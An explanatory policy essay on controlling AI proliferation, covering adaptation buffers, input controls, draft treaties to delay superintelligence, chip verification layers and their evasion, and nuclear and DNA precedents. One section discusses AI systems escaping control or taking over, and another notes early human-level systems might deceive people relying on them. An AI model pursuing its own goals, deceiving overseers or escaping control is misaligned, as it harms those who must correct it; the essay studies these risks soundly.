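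If controls on access only buy time, their value depends on how people use that time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should use the time to make attacks less damaging. She was responding to proposals to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model parameters and building in safeguards.

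Toner distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to know how close companies are to AGI has a frontier target, and it can concentrate on the few largest training runs. Stopping novices from engineering smallpox is a fixed-capability target, which requires the government to watch more people every year. She compares this second kind of target to a world in which bomb-makers need less and less uranium. Officials could at first track large stockpiles and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

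Toner calls the time available for preparation an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when the necessary models are widely available. In that time, governments could help power and water companies improve their security, and software makers could use the best models to strengthen their products before attackers get equally good ones. Governments could also prepare for biological attacks by stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease more closely and funding drugs that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, but much of the work she describes does not involve AI.

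Developers can start the buffer earlier by testing how much their models help people make biological weapons. Toner believed when she wrote that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. Developers can also extend it by keeping new models private and delaying open releases, which she supports. She objects mainly to making nonproliferation the central strategy for more than a couple of years.

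*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends preparation because restricting development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. A vaccine stockpile, for example, could save lives whether ten groups or ten thousand had access to a dangerous model. Unlike restrictions on development, adaptation can also reduce harm without blocking beneficial uses.

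How much anyone can do depends on the length of the buffer. In the example of the three developers, the hobbyist needed ten years to train a model with capability X, but open-weight models have often followed the frontier within about a year. A year is enough to fix many software flaws or buy masks, but probably not to develop a universal flu vaccine, test it and persuade people to take it. Toner accepts that her strategy could fail if AI advances very fast, if several threats arrive together or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking.

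*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) predicts a more gradual process, closer to climate change than to the nuclear bomb. Many self-interested actors would each add a little to the risk, and Bostrom's vulnerable world would be unlikely. Slow change would leave more time to adapt. But the paper warns that the spread of AI is less visible to regulators and harder to police than development at major laboratories, so governments could be slow to notice that a buffer was ending.

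### Controlling what an attacker still needs

An AI model can explain how to make a weapon, but someone still has to make it. Sytsma argues that the materials and equipment needed for each kind of attack may remain scarce and controllable after the models no longer are. He expects controls on these materials and equipment to matter more in the long run than controls on the models. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

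Control of nuclear materials is the obvious precedent, but it has required an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

This approach suits some dangers much better than others. A biological attack needs a pathogen, equipment and some laboratory skill, whereas a cyberattack or the use of AI to manipulate people may need only a computer and an internet connection, which nobody could reasonably restrict. Even for pathogens, a sufficiently capable model might help its user make a controlled ingredient, find an uncontrolled substitute or deceive a supplier. The inputs can also become cheaper, which would create the same problem for governments as cheaper AI.

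One advantage of controls on inputs over controls on models is that officials do not need to know which model, if any, an attacker used.

### Building defenses instead of slowing down

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues for accelerating technologies that make defense easier everywhere without concentrating power. He thinks free societies do best when defense is easy. When it is hard, he expects that either people will fight one another until the strongest rule, or a supposed protector will take power permanently.

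He imagines a new virus spreading through a city in 2042. Public monitoring of sewage has caught earlier outbreaks, buildings filter their air, and pocket devices can detect the virus a day after scientists sequence it. Anyone can download instructions for making a vaccine in an ordinary medical facility. Most people do little, but enough wear masks or stay home when their devices warn them, and the outbreak ends within two months without anyone needing to know who made the virus or stop them from making it.

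Buterin doubts that restraint can replace such defenses. He argues that slowing technology sacrifices large benefits and is unstable unless a totalitarian government enforces it, because whoever cheats gets ahead. He counts nuclear nonproliferation as a success so far but says that strategies of this kind "cannot work forever". He is also wary of central control, since the authorities can be dangerous themselves. He thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

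Buterin's critics in AI safety replied that defenses could take decades to build, while superintelligence might arrive within six years. He found this the most compelling objection to his earlier work, and his answer reintroduces restraint. He would start with legal liability for harm, which could fall on the users, distributors and developers of AI, and even on owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks. That would give a hospital or a laboratory a reason to secure its computers. He prefers liability to rules based on training cost because such rules go out of date. A 2024 California bill applied mainly to models that cost over $100 million to train, and he notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million.

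If liability were not enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He suggests designing industrial AI chips to stop working unless three international bodies approve their operation every week. The approval would apply to all such chips or none, so nobody could exempt a favored company. Consumer devices would not need approval.

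Better algorithms would offset part of this cut. If they improved threefold a year, the remaining chips would be nine times as productive after two years. That would almost cancel a 90% cut, but a 99% cut would still leave developers with less than a tenth of their original effective compute. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly, though, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Buterin proposes this pause to give people time to prepare, which is also the purpose of Toner's buffer, and both oppose permanent restraint.

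### When attack is cheaper than defense

A better model does not always provide a good defense. Pilz and colleagues expect leading developers to be able to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do, and to run many more copies of their systems. In biology, however, even a very good model may not quickly find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues cite a review by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which found that the balance between offense and defense varies greatly among military technologies, with missiles probably favoring the attacker.

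Buterin's outbreak can illustrate the difficulty. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtered air halves that to 1.5. If 60% of people take precautions that cut their own risk by 60%, the average falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks. But if an attacker designed a virus that each infected person would normally pass to eight others, the same measures would only cut the average to about 2.6, and the virus would keep spreading. Defenders have to install filters in many buildings before they know which virus they will face, while the attacker can wait and choose one that spreads despite the filters.

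Defending software is easier in one respect, because a company that fixes a flaw can send the fix to millions of computers at little extra cost. But the owners still have to install it, and hospitals and power companies often run old systems that they cannot easily shut down, so attackers may have months to exploit a flaw after its discovery.

Defense can also be intrusive. Pilz and colleagues note that an AI system protecting a network may need permission to enter sensitive computers and act without waiting for a human. Protecting people from manipulation could require monitoring private messages. Pilz and colleagues also think that companies may not build such defenses without government contracts, and that governments may have to limit the capability itself if defenses are too weak or too invasive.

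Cheap attacks strengthen the case for restraint, but they do not make restraint easier to maintain. In Sytsma's terms, an attack that is hard to stop is worth more to the person planning it, so more actors will pay for the capability at any given price. A good defense reduces that demand. If a city can contain an outbreak in two months, fewer terrorists have a reason to start one, and the authorities have fewer people to keep from getting the capability. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves, would probably not be deterred by better defenses.

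### When the system itself is the danger

These defenses mostly assume that a person uses AI to do harm. If an AI system pursued its own goals and escaped control, a leader's more advanced model might not help, because it could have the same fault. Pilz and colleagues raise this problem and add that careful developers could lose part of their lead by spending more on safety and less on capability. A leader might correctly judge a system uncontrollable and refuse to run it, but falling costs would still let others build one.

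Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument for the same kind of reason. People have long experience of adapting when new technology gives criminals or terrorists more powerful tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less confident that adaptation would work. Adaptation also relies on learning from attacks that do limited damage, and a system that took control might leave no chance to try again.

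Some defenses against terrorists would still help against a runaway AI system. Secure computers would be harder for it to take over, and screening would make DNA orders harder for it to exploit. But these defenses are designed to stop people with limited skill and money, and a superintelligent system could find weaknesses that no human attacker had considered. Defenders could not test their work against such a system without building one.

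Preparation for this danger therefore cannot replace restraint on building the system. Developers could coordinate a pause after finding a capability too dangerous to pursue, but Pilz and colleagues think this would probably work only while few actors have access. They warn that a longer pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute to stop the growing number of others who could build the same thing, and that even these measures might not achieve full control.

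## Treaty and verification designs, and how long they could hold

No treaty limits how capable an AI system may be, but several groups have worked out what one would need. Their designs show what inspectors would have to find and monitor, and how that list would grow as dangerous systems took less compute to train. Nobody has tried these designs, so they cannot prove that enforcement would succeed.

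### What a ban would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to postpone superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely. The four researchers who wrote it work at MIRI and think the wait could last decades. They call their numbers best guesses and acknowledge that the political will for such a deal does not yet exist.

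The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. The researchers estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The treaty sets different rules for training runs of different sizes.

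- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP,** training is illegal.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP,** developers must submit their code, data and compute estimate in advance and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must agree in writing before training starts. (A note on this article describes the rule as reporting without approval, so the draft contradicts itself here.)
- **Below 10²² FLOP,** anyone may train a model without telling the authorities.

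Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, 50 to 100 of which had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight models that nobody can withdraw, so the treaty instead limits further training of them to 10²³ FLOP.

The ban would cover fairly ordinary projects like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The limit roughly matches the earlier estimate for thirty years of human learning, so it protects only while training methods remain much less efficient than people.

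Governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a facility declared to the treaty's technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. The researchers calculate that this many chips could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Large data centers could stay in place under private ownership, while the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

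Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips, because it is large and uses a lot of power, and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The 16-chip limit is therefore already near the edge of what they consider enforceable.

New chips would be easier to track than old ones, since only a few companies make them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared facility, and the treaty's leaders could cap yearly production to keep any country from stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement.

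### Who could tighten or enforce the rules

Better training methods would eventually make the thresholds too high. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that a dangerous system now takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If that requirement fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop below 10²⁴ in less than six years, and a run just under the legal limit could then produce a dangerous system.

Scher and colleagues would let the technical body test newly trained models and propose lower thresholds. A review conference would also meet every three years. The technical body's director could impose an urgent change immediately, but it would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The thresholds could therefore keep pace with technology only as long as both governments kept agreeing.

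The same veto weakens inspections. Any country could ask to inspect a suspicious site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Each could still use its own intelligence agencies and accept information from whistleblowers, who would be entitled to asylum and protection from retaliation under the treaty.

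A country with credible evidence of a serious violation could respond without the council's permission. Except in emergencies, it would try sanctions and diplomacy first, but the treaty would also allow cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. Other members would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression, though that promise would be hard to rely on if one nuclear power bombed another.

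The agreement has no end date. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

The researchers considered a stricter design that would destroy AI chips and dismantle the factories that make them. A country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to stop it. Their proposal instead lets chips remain in use so people can keep the benefits of existing AI. This makes the treaty easier to accept, but a violator would already have the hardware it needed.

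### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing without letting rivals copy the owners' models or read their data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, called "layers", based on published research and 18 interviews with experts.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
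|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips record what they run for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that the other side may not trust |
| Devices on the network | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate how much computing took place, and trusted chips repeat parts of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and the need for separate trusted computers |
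| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The sensors can let inspectors check an operator's claims without seeing everything. Suppose a data center's power use indicates that its chips performed 100 units of computation in a month, but the operator declared only 80. Inspectors then know that 20 units are undeclared, even if they have never seen the model. They can also pick a small part of the declared work and rerun it on their own chips to see whether the results match.

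Any one of the six layers could in principle verify compliance, with the others as backups. If each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation (an invented figure), a violator would escape all six once in 64 attempts. With only whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, the violator would escape once in eight. The real chance of detection would probably be lower, because keeping the team small and loyal could defeat all three of those methods at once.

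Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to be vulnerable to evasion until engineers make substantial progress on them. The layers that rely on people could start sooner. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors at data centers and switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. They estimate that secure monitoring features for new chips would take another two to five years to develop.

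The six layers apply to large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as using thousands of AI chips for several months. Rules for smaller equipment may face political as well as technical barriers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) considers some agreements workable but expects detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons to face severe political difficulty.

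### Restricting research

Limits on chips do not stop researchers from finding ways to train a dangerous system with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues argue that if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, "any non-draconian verification regime would only be able to survive a few years". They also worry about sudden jumps. By one published estimate, the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A jump like that could make the thresholds unsafe before anyone had time to lower them.

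They therefore propose restricting the research itself. Governments would control or ban research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, spreading training across distant computers, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. Chip limits alone would leave much training research possible, because about half of the training innovations in the 2025 count described earlier needed no more than eight H100s, and the treaty lets anyone own 16 without monitoring.

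Enforcing these rules would require monitoring people. Inspectors could interview researchers, work inside companies that once did AI research, and track where former AI researchers live and work. The number of people monitored would depend on how broadly governments apply the rules. The draft puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred essential to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

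In 1994, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, so that other countries would not recruit them. Paying AI researchers to do other work might similarly prevent some violations. But a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI, and Scher and colleagues accept that such a project would be much harder to detect than a large laboratory.

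### Losing the option to restrain AI

Barnett, who also helped draft the treaty, asks in *The Closing Window* what could make this kind of restraint impossible before governments decide they want it. He lists fifteen developments in four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Ways to defeat chip monitoring |
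| Training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer | Training across scattered computers; failure of research limits | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate autonomously | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; lack of deterrence |

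The ratings are Barnett's judgments, but most of the severe ones have a clear reason, which is that governments could not reverse the change. A better training method permanently reduces the compute that everyone needs, because governments cannot make people forget it, whereas they can rebuild an inspection agency or negotiate with a country that refused to join.

Trained models create a different problem, because inspectors cannot confirm that every copy has been deleted. Barnett points out that developers make many copies of a model across many chips during training, and that the finished files are easy to copy again. Even a company that deleted them all could not prove it to a rival government. With missiles, inspectors can count them as workers cut them up.

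Barnett's category of dangerous models includes systems that could do much of the work of AI research, even if they could not cause a catastrophe themselves. Governments may not recognize when a company has built such a system. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so Barnett recommends acting early instead of waiting for a clear warning. The steps he suggests would preserve the option to stop later without stopping anything now. They include recording where AI chips are, encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it, and keeping chip production in a few places.

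If a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. Because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, they would have to monitor small clusters that they could safely ignore under a ban on training alone.

Inspectors would also have to judge what the model was doing. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than ordinary use does, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slow connections between chips could allow people to use a model but not train one. There is no such physical difference between permitted and forbidden uses. Questions about a virus might come from a vaccine laboratory or a terrorist. Inspectors would have to examine the work itself or ensure that the chips ran only approved models, and either check would reveal more about what people do with their computers.

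### A deal meant to end

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a different kind of agreement, called Plan A. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarizes the scenario in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and put them in data centers that each side can inspect. They then together raise the permitted level of AI capability step by step until the mid-2030s, when they pause at systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Those systems spend years in guarded data centers working on how to make superintelligence safe.

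In another summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that around 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare. They estimate that verification equipment would cost a few billion dollars initially and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Each country would regulate its own companies.

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The plan assumes that a rival will hide the rest and use them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The project calculates that such a secret program would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly designing better ones) and gain a decisive advantage.

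A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the pace of research. If a country hid 1.5% of its chips, training methods would have to become 67 times more efficient before the hidden chips could do what the country's entire stock could do at the start. If efficiency tripled every year, that would take just under four years. An intelligence explosion might require far more computation than this, so the calculation does not contradict the project's estimate. But the plan also requires companies to publish their research so that no one company gets too far ahead, and a secret program could use those discoveries too. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the project's team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

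Hidden chips and politics both limit how long the plan can last. Alexander notes that the START agreements, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and methods also keep improving. If a university's computers could train a dangerous system, neither side could be sure that the other was not doing so somewhere. He concludes that the two governments should get what they want from the deal within "a decade or two".

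The MIRI researchers and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether powerful AI can safely help with the remaining safety research. Scher and colleagues think that using early human-level systems to solve the safety problem might work, but call it an irresponsible gamble because those systems might be unable to solve it quickly, or might pursue their own goals and deceive the people relying on them. Their treaty avoids this risk by banning anyone from training such systems, but it has to last until humans solve the problem with only today's weaker AI to help.

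Plan A could end much sooner, but its brilliant AI systems would be the kind of model that Barnett believes governments could never verifiably delete. It relies on physical security to contain them. Connections out of the data centers would be so slow that copying a model through them would take decades, and guards would search everyone who left. But if the agreement collapsed in 2037, each government would still have those models on its territory and could use them as it liked.

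### How enforcement would widen

As the compute needed to train a dangerous system falls, inspectors have to check smaller and smaller computers. The table uses the same invented starting point as the earlier 50,000-fold example, in which training a dangerous system takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, about 16,000 H100s could do that in a year. The last two columns show how long it would take until fewer H100s would be enough, first if training methods improve threefold a year, and then if limits on research slow that improvement to 30% a year.

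| Chips needed for a year-long run | What inspectors would have to find | At threefold a year | At 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 H100s | Large data centers | Now | Now |
| 1,000 | Smaller data centers, which may be hard to detect | 2.5 years | 11 years |
| 100 | Clusters in ordinary buildings | 5 years | 19 years |
| 16 | Clusters the draft treaty leaves unmonitored | 6 years | 26 years |
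| 1 | Individual chips | 9 years | 37 years |

In the early years, inspectors could concentrate on a limited number of companies with very large buildings and high electricity use. By the third row, they would need sales records, tips and searches to find clusters that might belong to universities, small businesses or criminals. After that, the treaty's 16-chip exemption would have to end, and eventually inspectors could suspect anyone who has a single powerful chip.

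That chip might not be expensive by then. If price-performance kept improving 30% a year, an H100's worth of computing power, which cost about $30,000 in 2023, would cost around $3,000 after another nine years. The draft treaty would restrict research on better AI chips to prevent this. But consumer electronics would also have to stop improving, or at least stop becoming more useful for AI.

The table also shows that if limits on research slowed progress from threefold to 30% a year, inspectors would have 26 years instead of six before the 16-chip exemption became dangerous. That could be long enough for the safety research to succeed. Governments would be watching researchers to avoid having to watch everyone with a computer. But a single discovery that escaped their control could eliminate many of those years at once.

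Barnett thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some limits on research. The fastest estimates of algorithmic progress he cites are far above the rates in the table.

### Whether chip rules become surveillance

Many readers of Plan A objected that it would create a global surveillance state like Bostrom's panopticon. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten), Alexander responded by comparing the rules for AI chips with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers must register with the government and admit inspectors, and pharmacies must keep the drug secure and record each sale. These rules annoy doctors and patients, but a month's supply still costs about $14, and most people never notice them.

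He argues that chips should be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories and the companies are larger. He estimates that the rules would move the AI chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th in how strictly it is regulated. Nobody would need a license for a phone or laptop. The US government had already imposed rules in January 2026 that make chip sellers check their customers' identities and security, and hardly anyone had complained that these threatened freedom.

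Alexander does accept some larger drawbacks. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, although nobody would search people's computers for old ones. He notes that governments are already restricting powerful models. The United States temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, then let it return with more safeguards. A developer cannot add such safeguards to a model that people have already downloaded.

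Consumer devices might also need rules later. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, too many for anyone to recruit in secret. If world production of these devices seemed likely to double, the planners would consider taxing or capping it, or redesigning the chips so they could not train AI. Without an AI-driven economic boom, Alexander expects production to double in the mid-2030s, and he says governments could wait to see whether the rules were needed.

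But this calculation also depends on training methods. If methods improved threefold a year, the share of devices needed to match today's frontier would fall from 5% or 10% to about 0.1% in four years. That is still millions of devices, and coordinating them would be difficult. The largest decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips. Even so, the safety margin would shrink much faster than one would expect from the production figures.

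The comparison with medicines also holds only while dangerous AI needs a huge data center. Authorities can regulate Xanax lightly because most of it comes from registered factories. Alexander contrasts this with the ban on cocaine, which has led to armed raids, street searches and violent cartels. Regulating huge data centers resembles inspecting drug factories. If people could build dangerous AI at home, enforcement could come to resemble the war on drugs, except that missing a single violator might be catastrophic.

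Alexander largely concedes this in *Introducing Plan A*. He writes that stopping the underlying technology entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions", and he wants the deal to achieve its purpose before governments face that choice. His defense of chip regulation is therefore persuasive for a temporary agreement covering large data centers, but it does not answer the objection if the safety research takes longer than planned.

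If superintelligence were still unsafe in 2040, the two governments might extend the agreement and begin inspecting smaller computers, or they might let companies proceed. An extension would be easier because they would already have inspectors, chip records and remote shutdown controls. Alexander hopes to prevent abuse by spreading AI among ten to fifteen companies in several countries, but he worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the restrictions without the measures for sharing power. Under the draft treaty, which has no planned end date, governments would choose between keeping the restrictions and letting companies proceed with a system for monitoring researchers already in place.

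## The historical record of controls on technologies that became cheaper

Nobody has yet tried to enforce a treaty like these on AI, but governments have tried for decades to keep other dangerous technologies scarce as they became cheaper. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people once feared. Most companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, though usually no law requires it. American export controls on encryption collapsed in the 1990s.

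### Nuclear weapons and the centrifuge

Four countries had nuclear weapons in March 1963, when Kennedy warned in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless talks on a test ban succeeded. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few weapons and dismantled them around 1990.

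Kennedy was arguing for a treaty, so his numbers described what he feared would happen without one. Governments agreed on a partial test ban that August, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to their civilian nuclear sites.

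The inspectors concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium because these are the hardest parts of a bomb to make. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical but slightly heavier. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235, so to make it from natural uranium, a plant has to raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 about 1,250-fold.

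Early plants did this by gaseous diffusion, pushing uranium gas through porous barriers. Each stage multiplied the ratio by at most 1.004, so a plant needed at least ln(1,250)/ln(1.004), or about 1,800, stages. A gas centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. Even an early model multiplies the ratio by about 1.2, so a plant needs only about 40 stages.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser. The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and enrich enough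 uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014. The comparison shows how far the minimum cost of a weapons program had fallen, but not how much cheaper each kilogram of enriched uranium became, because the plants differ greatly in output.

Centrifuges are also easier to hide. A diffusion plant uses about 10,000 watts per square meter, while a centrifuge plant uses about 160, similar to a restaurant, so infrared cameras cannot pick it out. A centrifuge plant also leaks so little gas that detectors more than a few kilometers away would miss it. Even a plant that isn't hidden is a risk, because one that fuels a single commercial reactor could instead produce enough material for dozens of weapons a year. Its operators could start converting it within days.

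### Motives and supply controls

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls cover. Kemp and his colleagues studied 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries had succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. The centrifuge a country needs to make a bomb has not changed since the 1960s, while ordinary engineering has improved almost everywhere.

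In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says the technical barrier to building nuclear weapons disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. If he is right, supply controls cannot be the main reason so few countries have built them since then. He points out that Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges and went no further. He thinks most states with the capability are content to know they could build a bomb if they had to, and would rather keep their trade and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation. He therefore wants governments to address the threats and the desire for status that lead states to seek weapons.

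Kemp would keep supply controls because they still restrict more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and further hinder governments that cannot run a research program well. His clearest example is Libya, which failed to build a weapon even though it bought centrifuge parts and designs from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had copied European blueprints for Pakistan.

In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins replies to Kemp that American nuclear experts have been divided since 1945 over whether to concentrate on supply or on motives. The two are hard to separate. A government may lose interest in a bomb because it expects inspectors to discover the project and other countries to respond with sanctions or air strikes, so its motive for restraint depends on enforcement. Secrecy may also have made a difference to the countries that built centrifuges,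 even though a country could build them without help, because the programs in Pakistan, Iran and Libya all drew on stolen designs.

Still, Kemp provides strong evidence against the view that restraint must end when a technology becomes affordable. North Korea is the only country to have acquired nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998.

### Inspections and detection in 2026

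Inspectors can no longer account for much of Iran's nuclear material. Iran stopped admitting them to its main nuclear sites after Israel and the United States bombed those sites in June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that by November 2026, the IAEA could not verify the location of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or rule out that Iran had diverted it. Iran also had not let inspectors see an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack.

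The 2025 bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants but ended the inspections there. The draft superintelligence treaty would permit strikes on data centers as a last resort. Such strikes could also leave other governments knowing less about what remained.

Nuclear arms treaties are also in trouble. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In May, the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. SIPRI estimates that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. The total has fallen since the Cold War, but SIPRI expects it to start rising.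 The NPT is still in force, however, and no tenth country has announced that it has a nuclear weapon.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, ask whether inspectors can keep up with technologies that make weapons programs smaller and easier to hide, such as 3D printing and AI models that can replace some expert knowledge. They define an index as *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*), where *P* is the ability to hide a program at time *t* and *D* is the ability to detect one. A positive value would mean a secret program is more likely to succeed. They start with *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, which gives −30, because most experts think detection is well ahead.

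They expect the ability to hide a nuclear weapons program to grow differently from the ability to detect one. Commercial demand improves the technologies that help with hiding, even when nobody is seeking a bomb, while detection tends to improve in jumps after a crisis. For example, the IAEA gained broader inspection powers only after the discovery in 1991 that it had missed most of Iraq's secret program.

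Suppose *P* rises by 5 points every year and *D* rises by 15 points every five years; both rates are invented. Detection stays ahead for nine years. A secret program then has the advantage for one year before the second upgrade, for three years before the third, and permanently after that. Allison and Herzog don't offer their index as a forecast, and AI could also help inspectors analyze satellite images and trade records. Still, their argument implies that upgrading detection regularly could prevent gaps that would remain if upgrades came only after a failure.

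### Synthetic DNA

Biologists can send a genetic sequence to a company and receive the physical DNA by mail. The price fell from on the order of $10 per base, or letter, of the sequence around 2000 to about 10 cents by the late 2010s. A hundredfold fall over 17 years means a dollar bought about 30% more DNA each year, close to the rate at which AI chips have improved.

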